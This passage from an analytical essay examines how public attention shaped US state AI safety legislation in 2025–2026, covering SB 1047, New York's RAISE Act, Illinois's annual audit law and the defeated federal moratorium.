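Public attention is a poor guide to whether an AI bill passes. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act were both well known, and only the RAISE Act became law. Illinois's bill passed with little publicity, but little-publicized bills also fail. Of the 1,102 AI bills MultiState found in 2025, a dozen, in nine states, were about AI safety. By July 2026 only three states had an AI safety law, so bills in at least six of the nine, none as well known as SB 1047, had not yet become law.

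The strictest provisions all appeared in well-known bills, and none became law. They were the liability and shutdown rules of SB 1047, the release ban in the original RAISE Act, and the Senate draft's power to block models. The strictest rule that did become law, the annual audit, came out of the quietest negotiation. Publicity may help defeat strict rules, but strict rules also attract publicity, because they give companies a reason to fight and journalists a conflict to report. If SB 1047 had required only published safety plans, fewer people would have heard of it, and Newsom might have signed it the first time.

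The moratorium on state AI laws is the only case in which attention plainly changed the result, and it did so by blocking a measure. Companies wanted the clause, and it passed one chamber almost unnoticed, then lost by 98 votes once governors and attorneys general objected. This fits Culpepper's theory and Leicht's account of broad coalitions equally well. The defeat gave the state laws only limited protection, since Trump's order of December 2025 targeted them by other means, and both of the main federal drafts of 2026 would have overridden some of them.

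The order of events may matter more than the amount of attention at any one time. SB 1047 failed in public, and its sponsor came back with a milder bill. New York's governor used that bill to weaken a stricter one, and Illinois legislators then added audits to it in private. Publicity seems to have put AI laws on the agenda, and less public bargaining seems to have decided their wording. If so, advocates who stopped campaigning publicly after 2024 might have had nothing to bargain over in 2026, though public campaigning alone would have given them little influence on the text.

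Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations from simpler ones. Democrats controlled all three states that passed safety laws, while Trump opposed federal regulation, so party control could account for most of the outcomes. The cases also provide little evidence about the effect of real public salience, because none of these bills was a major concern for ordinary voters. Leicht's warning is mainly about what will happen when AI becomes a major concern, and data centres are the closest test of it so far.

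A better test would need changes in attention that the bills did not cause. Researchers could use Eisensee and Strömberg's approach to compare state AI bills whose committee votes happened to fall in weeks crowded with other news to similar bills voted on in quiet weeks. There are too few safety bills for this, but more than a thousand AI bills a year might be enough. If companies won more amendments in the crowded weeks, that would support Culpepper's theory much more strongly than any single case can.

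### Duties that continue after interest fades

Downs thought that institutions created at the height of public interest usually outlast it. The three state laws create few institutions, but they impose duties that recur without a new vote. Under SB 53, developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and they may not punish whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's 72-hour reporting requirement takes effect in January 2027, and The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for developers.

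Illinois has the most durable arrangement because its law requires an audit every year, whether or not AI is in the news. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Each incident report also gives officials new facts and may revive interest in AI.

Only the attorney general can enforce these laws in each state, and private citizens cannot sue, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. An attorney general with a crowded agenda might not pursue a late report. Scott Wisor of Secure AI told Dougherty that the audits check only whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company could pass while releasing something dangerous.

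The details of those audits will be worked out between the signing in July 2026 and the start date in 2028, and few people outside the industry are likely to be watching during that time. Culpepper would expect companies to have the most influence then. Legislators can also change their minds before a law takes effect. In 2025, Colorado's legislators postponed the first broad state law on AI and consumer protection, according to MultiState. If Congress passed a three-year freeze on state laws in 2027, the first audit in Illinois might not happen until 2030.

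The Senate's rejection of the moratorium left states free to regulate AI but created no duties. The moratorium's opponents would have to organise again each time someone revived it.

Senator Hickenlooper's office proposed a different way to make interest last, a select committee that would keep a "constant spotlight on AI". Its members' and staff's jobs would require them to keep returning to the subject. Such committees often can't send bills to the full chamber, though, so this one might keep senators informed about AI without giving them more time to vote on it.
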